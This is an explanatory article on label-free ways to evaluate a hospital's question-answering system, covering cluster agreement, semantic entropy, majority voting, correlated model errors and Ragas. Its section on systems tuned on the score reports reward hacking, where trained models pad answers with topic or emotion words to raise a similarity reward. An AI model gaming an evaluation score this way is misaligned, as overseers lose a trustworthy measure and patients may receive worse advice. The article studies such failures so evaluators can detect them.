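Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 62% for decimals such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

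This task is harder than the hospital needs, because the model has to work out that 20 is more than 15, whereas a leaflet normally states the number that the answer should repeat. But *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that numbers with shared digits often have more similar embeddings than numbers of similar size. "Avoid lifting for 6 weeks" and "Avoid lifting for 16 weeks" might therefore have very similar embeddings.

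Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared near-copies of a text that contained one false detail, such as "beryllium surface" for "magnesium surface", with faithful rewrites in different words. A small embedding model gave the near-copies an average similarity to the original of 0.99 and the faithful rewrites 0.83, and it placed the false version closer in 99.6% of 8,327 cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap, but the near-copies still scored much higher when compared with only the shortest quarter of rewrites. After retraining, the model placed the faithful version closer in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%. The retrained model also penalised texts for leaving facts out, so it is a poor choice for scoring answers, because a good answer usually needs only part of a passage.

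Using the wrong name moves an answer to a different cluster only if it changes what the answer is about. Writing "catheter" instead of "pessary" may well do that, but naming the wrong painkiller probably won't.

To test whether the score detects these errors, the evaluator can corrupt one fact in each answer and score the answers again. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) describes how to do this automatically. The software negates a sentence that doesn't already contain a negation, or replaces a name, place or date with another of the same type from elsewhere in the document. A hospital would also replace doses and lengths of time. If the agreement rate hardly changes, the score can't detect these errors.

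Frias's results suggest adding a control, in which a model rewords each answer without changing its meaning. If correct rewording lowers agreement more than corruption does, the score depends more on wording than on truth. Somebody should check a sample of the corrupted and reworded answers, because some corruptions leave an answer true and some rewordings make it false.

### Answers that are merely on the subject

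"Cleaning your pessary is an important part of pessary care" is closely on topic but gives a patient no useful information. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested search models on an extreme version of this problem. The test paired a text that repeated the name in the question several times but lacked the answer with a text that contained the answer surrounded by eight unrelated sentences. Eight models ranked the text with the answer first in only 0.4% to 8% of 250 cases. The unrelated sentences partly explain this result, but extra mentions of the name still raised the score in a separate comparison where both texts contained the answer.

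The evaluator can test for this failure with the question-only baseline, the score a system would get by repeating each question. If a real system scores about the same, its agreement rate is no evidence that its answers contain anything useful.

Invented details are harder to detect because the answer still has content. A more powerful embedding model may not help. Sinha also tried a larger one from OpenAI on the errors ChatGPT had made up, and it did no better than the distance score.

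Shuffling the answers among all the questions lowered the hospital's agreement rate from 82% to 10%, which is the chance agreement C. This drop shows only that the answers are related to their questions' subjects. If the evaluator instead shuffles answers only among questions with the same source cluster, patients who asked about cleaning a pessary get answers about fitting one, and nearly every answer is wrong. The agreement rate is still exactly 82%, because each cluster's questions have the same set of answers as before. This is true for any embedding model and any number of clusters.

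Outdated advice can pass for a different reason. If the leaflet was revised in March and the old version is still in the collection, a question, its source passage and the system's answer may all come from the old version. Even if the question comes from the new version, both versions will almost certainly be in the same cluster. The usual symptom is an answer that agrees even though its source passage has a newer version. To test for this, the evaluator can take questions from recently revised passages, let the system search only the old versions, and see whether agreement falls. If it doesn't, the hospital needs a separate check on the dates of the passages the system retrieves.

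### Correct answers that disagree

Some correct answers count as errors, which lowers the true-agreement rate s. The causes have different symptoms:

| Cause | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Several clusters contain the fact | The retrieved passage is in another cluster but also answers the question | Read 30 disagreements beside the retrieved passages |
| The answer is very short | Agreement rises with the length of the answer | Expand 50 short answers into full sentences and rescore them |
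| The answer combines passages | Its sentences fall into different clusters | Score each sentence separately |
| The answer is in another language or style | Agreement is low for one group of users | Translate or reword answers that agreed, and rescore them |
| The passage is near a cluster border | The result changes with the random seed | Recluster with ten seeds and several values of k |

Before accepting a generated question, the evaluator can prevent some cases of the first problem by searching for other passages that answer it. The third problem affects questions that no single passage can answer. *MH-RAG-DIVE* (Brehme, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2026) generates such questions by taking a passage, finding a similar one in another document, and having a model write a question that needs both. In a human check, 95% of these questions did need both passages. A correct answer may then belong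 to two clusters, so the evaluator should record both source passages and check whether the answer's sentences cover both clusters.

Leaving out questions that require combining passages would make scoring easier, but it could make a system look too good. Brehme and colleagues tested a company's system for answering questions about its software. It answered 88% of the company's existing questions correctly, but 65% of the researchers' questions. The company had already tuned the system on its own questions, and the researchers' questions came in conversations with follow-ups, so the need to combine passages explains only part of the difference.

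Michail and colleagues found that embedding models did better in languages with more training text, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. If a hospital's system answers in Romansh from English leaflets, its agreement rate could be lower than for English answers of the same quality. The difference between the two rates would then reflect the embedding model more than how well the system answers each group.

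### One embedding model in three places

It's convenient to use one embedding model to search for passages, run the round-trip check and make the clusters. But if the model can't tell two subjects apart, all three steps have the same fault.

Suppose the model confuses pessaries with catheters in 100 of 1,000 sound questions, and the system answers those 100 wrongly and the other 900 correctly. The round-trip check uses the same model and discards 80 of the 100 because the search doesn't return the source passage. The other 20 survive because the source passage appears further down the results, but the system still answers about the wrong device. If the model has also put both devices in one cluster, those 20 answers agree. If all the correct answers agree too, the agreement rate is 920 out of 920, or 100%, even though the system answers only 90% of the original questions correctly.

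Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, use keyword search to illustrate the general problem. If the evaluator treats the top ten results of a keyword search as the relevant documents, that search will get a perfect score. They also measured the effect with a model judge, using it to reorder the results of systems from a 2024 search evaluation and then to score the new order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The judge and the human assessors disagreed about the order of 18% of system pairs, more than twice the share for the original systems. The reordering did improve the results by human standards, so the judge was useful inside the system, but that use made it unsuitable for measuring the improvement.

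Using the same model to write the questions and to power a system being tested seems less serious. In the *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, GPT-based systems scored slightly too high on questions written by GPT-4, but questions written by T5, an older model, produced almost no bias towards T5-based systems. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), however, reports that systems based on language models got higher scores when the relevance judgments were synthetic. Cluster agreement uses the embedding model as a judge, so the results on synthetic judgments are probably the better guide.

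Brehme and colleagues checked for this bias in their own method, which uses an embedding model to choose passages. They tested systems with three different embedding models, and the results followed a pattern similar to the results on human-written questions. They still consider the question open and advise users to keep the possible bias in mind when choosing a system.

The evaluator can test for the problem by embedding the passages and answers with a model from another developer, clustering again, and comparing the scores of several systems. If the score falls a lot for the system that searches with the original model but only a little for the others, that suggests shared errors. Changing the model does not remove weaknesses that most models share. When Frias put the model that had done best in the audit into the faulty alarm tool, the tool did no better than chance on new texts.

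### Systems tuned on the score

Developers who use the agreement rate to guide improvements risk rewarding answers that repeat topic words. Prompting the system to begin every reply with "This answer is about looking after your pessary" could raise the score without changing the advice. Automatic training could lead to the same behavior, because it tends to reinforce whatever raises the reward.

Training on related scores has already had this effect. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrites video searches was rewarded for the relevance of the results. It started adding clauses that mentioned several things the user might want, because the relevance score was slightly higher for queries with broader keywords. A model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), trained to name the emotions in a recording, produced long lists of emotion words because each extra word was another chance to match the reference. The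 researchers then penalised length.

Optimising a similarity score can also fail without producing an obvious shortcut. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts and rewarded it with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. The score barely changed, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the original content. Rewards based on the content itself led the model to preserve substantially more of it, although BERTScore went down.

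In the hospital's system, this error would appear as a rising agreement rate together with longer answers, more repetition of the question, or no improvement when someone reads a sample. To test for it, the evaluator can delete opening sentences that only name the subject, then rescore the answers from before and after tuning. If the gain disappears, the system has learned to name the subject more often. Keeping one embedding model and one set of questions out of tuning also helps.

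### Reading the results together

This table uses invented results to compare the hospital's current system with the rival from the previous section. The current system searches with the embedding model used to make the clusters, and the rival uses a different one. The evaluator uses 20 clusters unless the table gives another number.

| What the evaluator scores | Current system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
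| Original answers | 82% | 79% |
| Questions with no answers | 79% | 79% |
| Answers shuffled among all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Answers with one fact corrupted | 81% | 78% |
| Answers reworded without changing the meaning | 76% | 73% |
| Original answers, different embedding model for the clusters | 73% | 78% |
| Original answers, 10 clusters | 87% | 83% |
| Original answers, 40 clusters | 70% | 74% |

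The shuffled answers show that both systems usually write about the right subject. But a system that only repeated the questions would score 79%, the same as the rival and only three points below the current system. The rival is in fact the more accurate system, but this score can't distinguish its answers from restated questions.

Corrupting a fact in every answer lowers each system's score by one point, while harmless rewording lowers it by six. The score is therefore more sensitive to wording than to errors in dates, doses or instructions. If corruption had lowered scores by 20 points, the next step would be to check whether the software had swapped device names, which would change the subject of the answer as well as the fact.

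Rebuilding the clusters with a different embedding model lowers the current system's score by nine points and the rival's by only one, which reverses their order. The unequal fall suggests that the current system's search and the original clusters make some of the same mistakes. If both scores had fallen nine points, the new clusters might simply be stricter. At least 180 answers agreed under the first model but disagree under the second, and these are worth checking.

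Scores normally fall as the number of clusters rises. Between 10 and 40 clusters, the current system loses 17 points and the rival loses nine. The larger drop could mean that more of the current system's answers are close to the right subject but not on it, or it could come from correct answers that fall near the new cluster borders. Reading some of the answers would show which. Until someone has done that, the hospital shouldn't choose the current system on the basis of its three-point lead.

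### A test set with eight kinds of answer

Corrupted answers test only a few types of error. The evaluator can build a more complete test with the eight answer categories from *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark and a scoring method called CAP. The benchmark has 8,827 answers to exam-style questions. A language model wrote them from the question, the gold answer, and a separate instruction for each category. People relabelled 1,638 of the answers, and their labels agreed well with the intended categories, with a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

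An evaluator can do the same with the source passage instead of the gold answer, and have someone who knows the leaflets check the results. The following invented set for the question "How should I clean my pessary?" assumes that another leaflet also offers cleaning at the clinic.

| Category | Answer | Should it count as correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Take it out once a week, wash it with mild soap and warm water, and leave it out overnight. | Yes |
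| Equivalent | Every seven days, remove it at bedtime, clean it with gentle soap and warm water, and put it back in the morning. | Yes |
| Alternative-correct | A nurse can clean it for you at the clinic. | Yes |
| Over-inclusive, valid | The exact answer, plus "Call the clinic if you notice any bleeding." | Yes |
| Partial | Wash it with mild soap. | Depends on the use |
| Over-inclusive, invalid | The exact answer, plus "Soak it in bleach first." | No |
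| Invalid | Wipe it with a dry cloth once a year. | No |
| Contradictory | Never take it out to clean it. | No |

All three wrong answers could easily fall into the pessary cluster, while the alternative-correct answer might fall among passages about clinic visits. A test with fifty questions and eight answers to each would show how often this happens. The evaluator should report the agreement rate for each category separately. Embedding similarity may not separate the categories even when a gold answer is available. On the CAP benchmark, BERTScore gave the better of two answers the higher score in only 56% of comparisons.

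The test set has equal numbers in each category, but real systems produce some kinds of answers much more often than others. Yotkova and colleagues had people classify about 1,000 answers from each of three language models. About 19% of the answers were alternative-correct and 18% were over-inclusive but valid, while only 17 of nearly 3,000 were contradictory. The models were answering exam-style questions without documents, so a hospital's system will have a different mix.

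The mix of errors matters because f is an average over the wrong answers a system actually gives. Suppose invalid answers agree with their source clusters 55% of the time, and over-inclusive answers with a false addition agree 95% of the time. If the first kind makes up 80% of the system's errors and the second kind 20%, f is 0.63. If they are equally common, f is 0.75. With s = 0.95 and an agreement rate of 82%, the accuracy formula gives 59% in the first case and 35% in the second. The test set doesn't show which case applies, so someone has to read a sample of the system's own answers.

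## Clustering several answers to the same question

Cluster agreement compares an answer with the passage its question came from. An evaluator can also compare answers with each other, by asking one system the same question ten times or asking ten systems once each. The evaluator then groups the answers by meaning and treats the largest group as probably correct. This method needs no source passage. It can also distinguish "call the clinic" from "wait for your next appointment", which cluster agreement treats alike.

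The reasoning is that a system with good grounds for an answer will tend to repeat it, while guesses will vary. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near zero, the ten replies would be almost identical even if the system were guessing, so the evaluator has to use a higher temperature.

Suppose the hospital's system gets the question "What should I do if I bleed while wearing my pessary?" ten times. Seven replies tell the patient to call the clinic, two say to wait for the next appointment, and one says to ignore the bleeding. The seven are all worded differently, so software has to detect that they mean the same thing.

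### Grouping by mutual entailment or embedding distance

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Their procedure needs only a model that can judge entailment:

1. Start a group with the first answer.
2. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. If each entails the other, add the answer to that group.
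3. If the answer matches no group, start a new one.

The model's input includes the question along with each answer, because an answer such as "Paris" entails nothing on its own. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the model's decisions were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

Mutual entailment can be too strict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about when a television service launched. Some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate clusters, although either answer would satisfy most people who asked.

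The alternative is to group answers whose embeddings are close together. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, embed each answer with its question and group the embeddings using k-medoids. This method is similar to k-means, but the centre of each group is one of the actual answers. They try several numbers of groups and reject any grouping in which one group is too loose. An evaluator can then read the central answer of each group to see what the group has in common.

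But what counts as "too loose" depends on a threshold, and Raveendran and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each model and dataset, using labels that marked which answers were correct. An evaluator without labels would have to guess the threshold. Their experiments also used short factual answers. For medical advice, mutual entailment is the safer choice, because embeddings often place an instruction close to its opposite.

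### The majority share and semantic entropy

The majority share is the number of answers in the largest group divided by the total, here 7/10. Semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers are divided. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the ten answers about bleeding give

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

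The maximum is 2.30, when all ten answers differ in meaning. The value is 0 when all ten have the same meaning, even if they all tell the patient to wait for her next appointment. On both measures, a system that gives the same dangerous advice every time scores better than one that gives the right advice seven times out of ten.

Grouping mistakes can lower or raise H. If the software merges "call the clinic" with "wait for your next appointment", the groups become 9 and 1 and H falls to 0.33. If it splits the seven correct answers into 4 and 3, H rises to 1.28. Splitting can also change which group is largest. If five correct answers are split into 3 and 2, a group of four identical wrong answers becomes the largest.

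Kuhn and colleagues used the model's probabilities for its answers rather than counting the answers. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three are treated as different and 0.33 if the first two are grouped. Many commercial systems return only text, without probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers works about as well.

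### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they drew ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at low temperature, which they checked for correctness. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

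The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. Raveendran and colleagues later found that their embedding method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the margins were small. For two of their four models, the embedding and entailment methods never differed by more than 0.02.

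Semantic entropy was meant to detect confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes a different form. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

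They also withheld the source passages from the models, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. A retrieval-augmented system always has passages, and if it fetches the wrong one or misreads the right one, it may well make the same mistake every time.

### Errors that repeat

Later tests found many consistent errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, 2026) tested four models on seven datasets. Among the questions the models got wrong, the share with all sampled answers in a single group ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia to 99% for invented financial texts with easily confused names. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers are in one group. With GPT-5.4, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several datasets it did no better than guessing.

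The grouping was part of the problem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by embedding similarity, and a related measure that uses the similarities directly, without grouping, reached 0.75 on the financial texts. The answers differed, but not enough to fall into separate groups. The probabilities of individual words also helped. On six of the seven datasets, when all the answers were in one group, the model was typically less certain of its words if the answer was wrong. Even so, between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers had lower uncertainty than the typical correct one.

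Better grouping would not solve the whole problem, because models learn common misconceptions from people and repeat them confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for a test that used mutual entailment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions.

The largest of these studies, Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), used 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The rank correlation between the majority answer's share and its correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was that consistent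 in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of three Claude models. The largest was the most consistent, but its high-agreement answers were wrong more often than the mid-sized model's (36% compared with 20%). These percentages don't apply to a hospital, because the questions were chosen to be hard and some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1-mini kept the same answer for only 35% of questions. A few answer keys also looked wrong.

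Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping as soon as a consensus formed would have used 60% fewer answers with the same error rate. Sampling ten answers for each of the hospital's 2,000 questions would mean 20,000 answers, so stopping early could save a lot of money.

Refusals are another kind of repeated answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" refuses with low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish its refusals from confident correct answers. An evaluator using either entropy or cluster agreement should count refusals separately.

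Some repeated errors disappear when the question is reworded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist under every rewording from those that at least one rewording corrects. It calls the persistent errors confabulations, the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' usage. Rewording is particularly important for retrieval-augmented systems, because the same wording usually retrieves the same passages. Asking ten times in the same words therefore tests only how the system writes its answer, while asking twice in each of five wordings also tests the search. The new wordings must not add hints. Errors that persist under all of them still have an entropy near zero.

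### The majority answer as a label

If the largest group of answers is usually right, an evaluator might use it in place of a gold answer. For short answers, this is a vote. *CEC-Zero* (Zhang and Lin, 2025) describes a way to vote on longer texts using embeddings. Zhang and Lin trained a model to correct Chinese spelling. The model wrote a batch of corrections, and they looked for a group of more than half whose embeddings were close together. The average of those embeddings became the target, and corrections near it earned a higher reward. Zhang and Lin justify this by saying the model is right most of the time. Where it isn't, the training would reinforce the common mistake. Their reward also used real corrected sentences, so the model's improvement doesn't show how accurate the majority targets were.

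When different systems vote, the majority may also be less accurate than the best system. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. An evaluator who used the vote as an answer key would mark the best model wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with the majority.

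### Ranking search systems with random judgements

Search researchers met this problem long before language models. Evaluating a search system normally requires relevance judgements, in which people decide which documents are relevant to each query. Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments*, tried choosing the "relevant" documents at random:

1. For each query, pool the top documents from every system. If 40 systems return the same document, put it in the pool 40 times.
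2. Draw documents from the pool at random and treat them as relevant.
3. Score every system against these documents, repeat the draw many times, and average the results.

The resulting rankings correlated with the official ones from the Text Retrieval Conference. The duplicates explain most of the correlation, because a document that 40 systems return is 40 times as likely to be picked on each draw as a document that only one returns. Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, found that counting how many systems returned each document worked as well as any of the more elaborate methods. In the data they checked, widely returned documents were more likely to be relevant.

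The random method ranked weak and average systems fairly well but put the best ones too low. Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems* (2003), explained this with a measure that ignores relevance. For each pair of systems, they divided the number of documents both returned by the number either returned, then averaged each system's overlap with all the others. Over five years of data, the tau correlation with the official ranking was 0.40 to 0.58 for average overlap and 0.39 to 0.52 for the random method. The correlation between the two methods was much higher, at 0.75 to 0.86.

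Aslam and Savell concluded that the random method measures "popularity" rather than "performance". Most systems work reasonably well, so resembling them is a fair sign of quality. But a system that finds relevant documents the others miss gets a lower score because its results are different.

The size of this penalty depends on which systems are in the comparison. *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation* (Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2010) repeated the random method on 16 datasets and got a tau between 0.44 and 0.74. On the 1999 data, the method placed the best system 113th out of 129, but on two other datasets it placed the best system first. The worst mistakes occurred where people had helped the best systems heavily, for example by reordering documents by hand, which made their results unlike any automatic system's. A hospital comparing nine ordinary systems with one that has a much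 better search might see the same effect.

### Estimating each source's accuracy

A simple vote gives every system the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates the right answers and each source's reliability together. They had in mind several doctors assessing the same patients. The calculation starts by provisionally treating the majority answer to each question as correct. It uses these answers to estimate each source's error rates, recalculates the probable answers with more weight on the reliable sources, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

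It may seem odd that this can work without any labels. Take three systems that each answer yes-or-no questions, and assume that each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Let the accuracies of the first two be a and b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

g = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which rearranges to

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three systems form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the third system's accuracy is c, the solution for the first is

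(2a − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

where g₁₂ is the agreement between the first and second systems, and so on. Suppose the agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 = 0.8 and a = 0.90. The same method gives 0.80 for b and 0.70 for c. Accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 would produce exactly the same agreement rates, so the evaluator also has to assume that the systems do better than chance.

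Weak supervision extends this idea to sources of any kind, including short programs that vote on some items and abstain on others. A label model estimates the accuracy of each source from the pattern of votes. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) used one to look for errors in the gold answers of a benchmark for database queries. Four language models each wrote a query for every question, and a set of small programs compared these with the gold query. On 298 questions with hand-checked labels, the full system had an F1 of 0.92 at finding the errors, compared with 0.89 for a majority vote of the four models. The system has other trained parts, so the label model may not account for all of the difference.

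All of these calculations assume that sources make errors independently. In the basic model, this means that once the right answer is fixed, knowing that one source is wrong gives no information about whether another is. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four independent models that are each right 65% of the time. The chance that all four are wrong and agree is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. If the four always failed on the same questions, it could be as high as 35%.

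When the assumption fails, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the first system is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, but the other two share many mistakes and agree on 90% of questions. The first system's errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The formula then gives about 68% for the best system and 95% for the other two. This is the popularity effect again, though the estimates look precise. Some label models, including the one in *SALUS*, also try to estimate correlations between sources, but it is hard to tell from agreement alone whether two sources share knowledge or mistakes.

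### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the independence assumption on two public collections of multiple-choice results and found that it clearly failed in both. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions both had answered wrongly.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
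|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. Choosing systems from different companies therefore helps somewhat, but it doesn't make their votes independent.

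Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because errors they shared with it counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

In the study of Colombian law, models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding also found shared errors between models from different companies. Gpt-4.1 and a small Claude model both got 15 science questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result was similar for the mid-sized Claude model. The largest had 12 shared errors with gpt-4.1, and chance could explain the excess agreement there.

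These percentages leave out how often two models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by dividing the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. If two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, miss ten of them together, and give the same wrong answer on six, the rate is 6/10, or 60%, by Kim and colleagues' measure and 6/30, or 20%, by this one. An evaluator who wants to know how often a vote will go wrong needs the second kind of measure.

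Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models agree on a wrong answer, because many models can choose the same plausible option. A system that writes its own answer can be wrong in many more ways. But systems that search the same leaflets can all make the same mistake if a leaflet contains an ambiguous sentence.

### Using both kinds of agreement

Answer agreement adds the most to cluster agreement when a system's errors are on the right subject but vary from one reply to the next. The two kinds of agreement can then help to explain each other:

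| | Nearly all ten answers mean the same | The ten answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group is in the source cluster | A correct answer, or a repeated misreading of the right leaflet | Unreliable advice on the right subject |
| Largest group is in another cluster | The search fetches the wrong leaflet every time, or two clusters contain the answer | The question is vague, or the system is guessing |

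Cluster agreement is most useful in the lower left cell. If the system answers a question about pessaries with catheter advice ten times, the entropy is 0, but the answers fall in the wrong cluster. Answer agreement is most useful in the upper right cell, where seven replies say to call the clinic and two say to wait.

Both methods fail when a system is consistently wrong. A system that misreads a pessary leaflet in the same way every time, or always quotes last year's version, will produce ten matching answers in the expected cluster. Using several systems doesn't necessarily help, since they may all retrieve the same outdated leaflet.

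How much the combination helps depends on how many errors are of this kind. In the earlier example, 1,194 of the hospital's 1,640 agreeing answers were correct, or 73%. Suppose the evaluator now asks each of those questions ten times and sets aside any with a majority share below 0.8. If this removes 200 of the wrong answers and 120 of the correct ones, 81% of the rest are correct. If the wrong answers are all stable, it removes only the 120 correct ones, and the share falls to 71%. The evaluator can't tell from the agreement figures which has happened, because in both cases the remaining answers look consistent and fall in the right clusters.

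## Checking answers against the source passage instead

Neither kind of agreement reveals a misreading that the system repeats every time. Detecting it requires comparing the content of the answer with that of the leaflet. Several label-free scores do this, but they differ in the inputs and resources they need and in the errors they miss.

According to the pessary passage, patients should take the device out once a week, wash it with mild soap and warm water, and leave it out overnight. Suppose three systems answer the question "How often should I take out my pessary to clean it?"

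- The correct answer is "Take it out every seven days and wash it with mild soap."
- The answer with a wrong number is "Take it out once every six weeks and wash it with mild soap."
- The off-topic answer is "Empty the catheter bag when it is two-thirds full."

Cluster agreement would probably accept the first two and reject the third.

### Similarity to a generated reference answer

If a model wrote a reference answer along with the question, the evaluator can score each reply by its similarity to that reference. This takes very little compute, because it needs only a word count or two embeddings. Suppose the reference is "Take it out once a week and wash it with mild soap and warm water." With articles left out, the F1 score is 0.69 for the correct answer, 0.74 for the one with the wrong number and 0.09 for the off-topic one. The wrong answer scores higher than the correct one because it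 shares the word "once" with the reference. Embeddings of "every seven days" and "once a week" might be similar, but embeddings often fail to distinguish numbers.

Comparing answers with a reference can still work fairly well on average. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, an old word-matching score called METEOR correlated surprisingly well with human ratings of the telecoms system's answers. Scores that only compared the answers with the fetched passages correlated weakly. But people wrote the reference answers in that study, and generated ones may be wrong. The study also tested only one system, so a score could have correlated with the ratings just by being higher on easy questions.

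### Testing claims for entailment

The kind of entailment model that groups answers by meaning can also estimate how likely a claim is to follow from a passage. In the example, both claims in the correct answer follow from the pessary passage. Only the claim about soap follows in the second answer, and no claim follows in the third. This check can detect a wrong number, a reversed instruction or an invented detail, even when the answer containing it is in the right cluster.

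In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a small entailment model on an ordinary laptop, where it checked 2,000 answers in nine minutes. On questions for which ChatGPT had written plausible wrong answers, the model caught 62.5% of the wrong answers, and 86.5% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

They also measured how similar the answers' embeddings were to the source's. About 74% of the time, a randomly chosen wrong answer was closer to its source than a randomly chosen correct answer was to its own. Cluster agreement relies on correct answers being closer. However, these wrong answers were designed to be plausible, and a real system's errors may be less extreme.

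Long texts are harder for small entailment models. On summaries of long documents, the model did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.567, partly because the software passed it only the first 800 characters of each document. Splitting the documents into chunks and comparing every summary sentence with every chunk raised the AUROC to 0.683, but took about twenty times as many model runs. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by checking each answer against its source passage rather than the whole leaflet.

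### The Ragas measures

A general language model can also split the answer into claims and then check them. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used toolkit that does this. It takes the question, the passages the system fetched and the answer, and computes three measures.

For faithfulness, the model breaks the answer into statements and decides whether each can be inferred from the passages. If S is the number of statements and V the number supported, then

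faithfulness = V / S

For answer relevance, the model reads the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of these questions and the original question q:

answer relevance = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Context relevance, which measures the search rather than the answer, is the share of sentences in the fetched passages that the model picks out as needed for the answer.

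The answer with the wrong number has a faithfulness score of 0.5 if the system fetched the pessary passage. Its answer relevance is high because "every six weeks" and "every seven days" both answer a question about how often to do something. Relevance is mainly useful for detecting evasive or off-topic answers.

Es and colleagues tested the measures on 50 Wikipedia pages, using an early ChatGPT model as the judge. Ragas agreed with human annotators on which of two texts was better in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness test was fairly easy because ChatGPT had written one answer from the page and the other without it.

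In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026) concluded that Ragas faithfulness had limited reliability in their setup. They asked ten questions about each of 13 theses, with three ways of splitting the text, for a total of 390 cases. The faithfulness calculation failed in 44% of these cases because the judge timed out or returned invalid values, while the other measures failed in only 2% to 3%.

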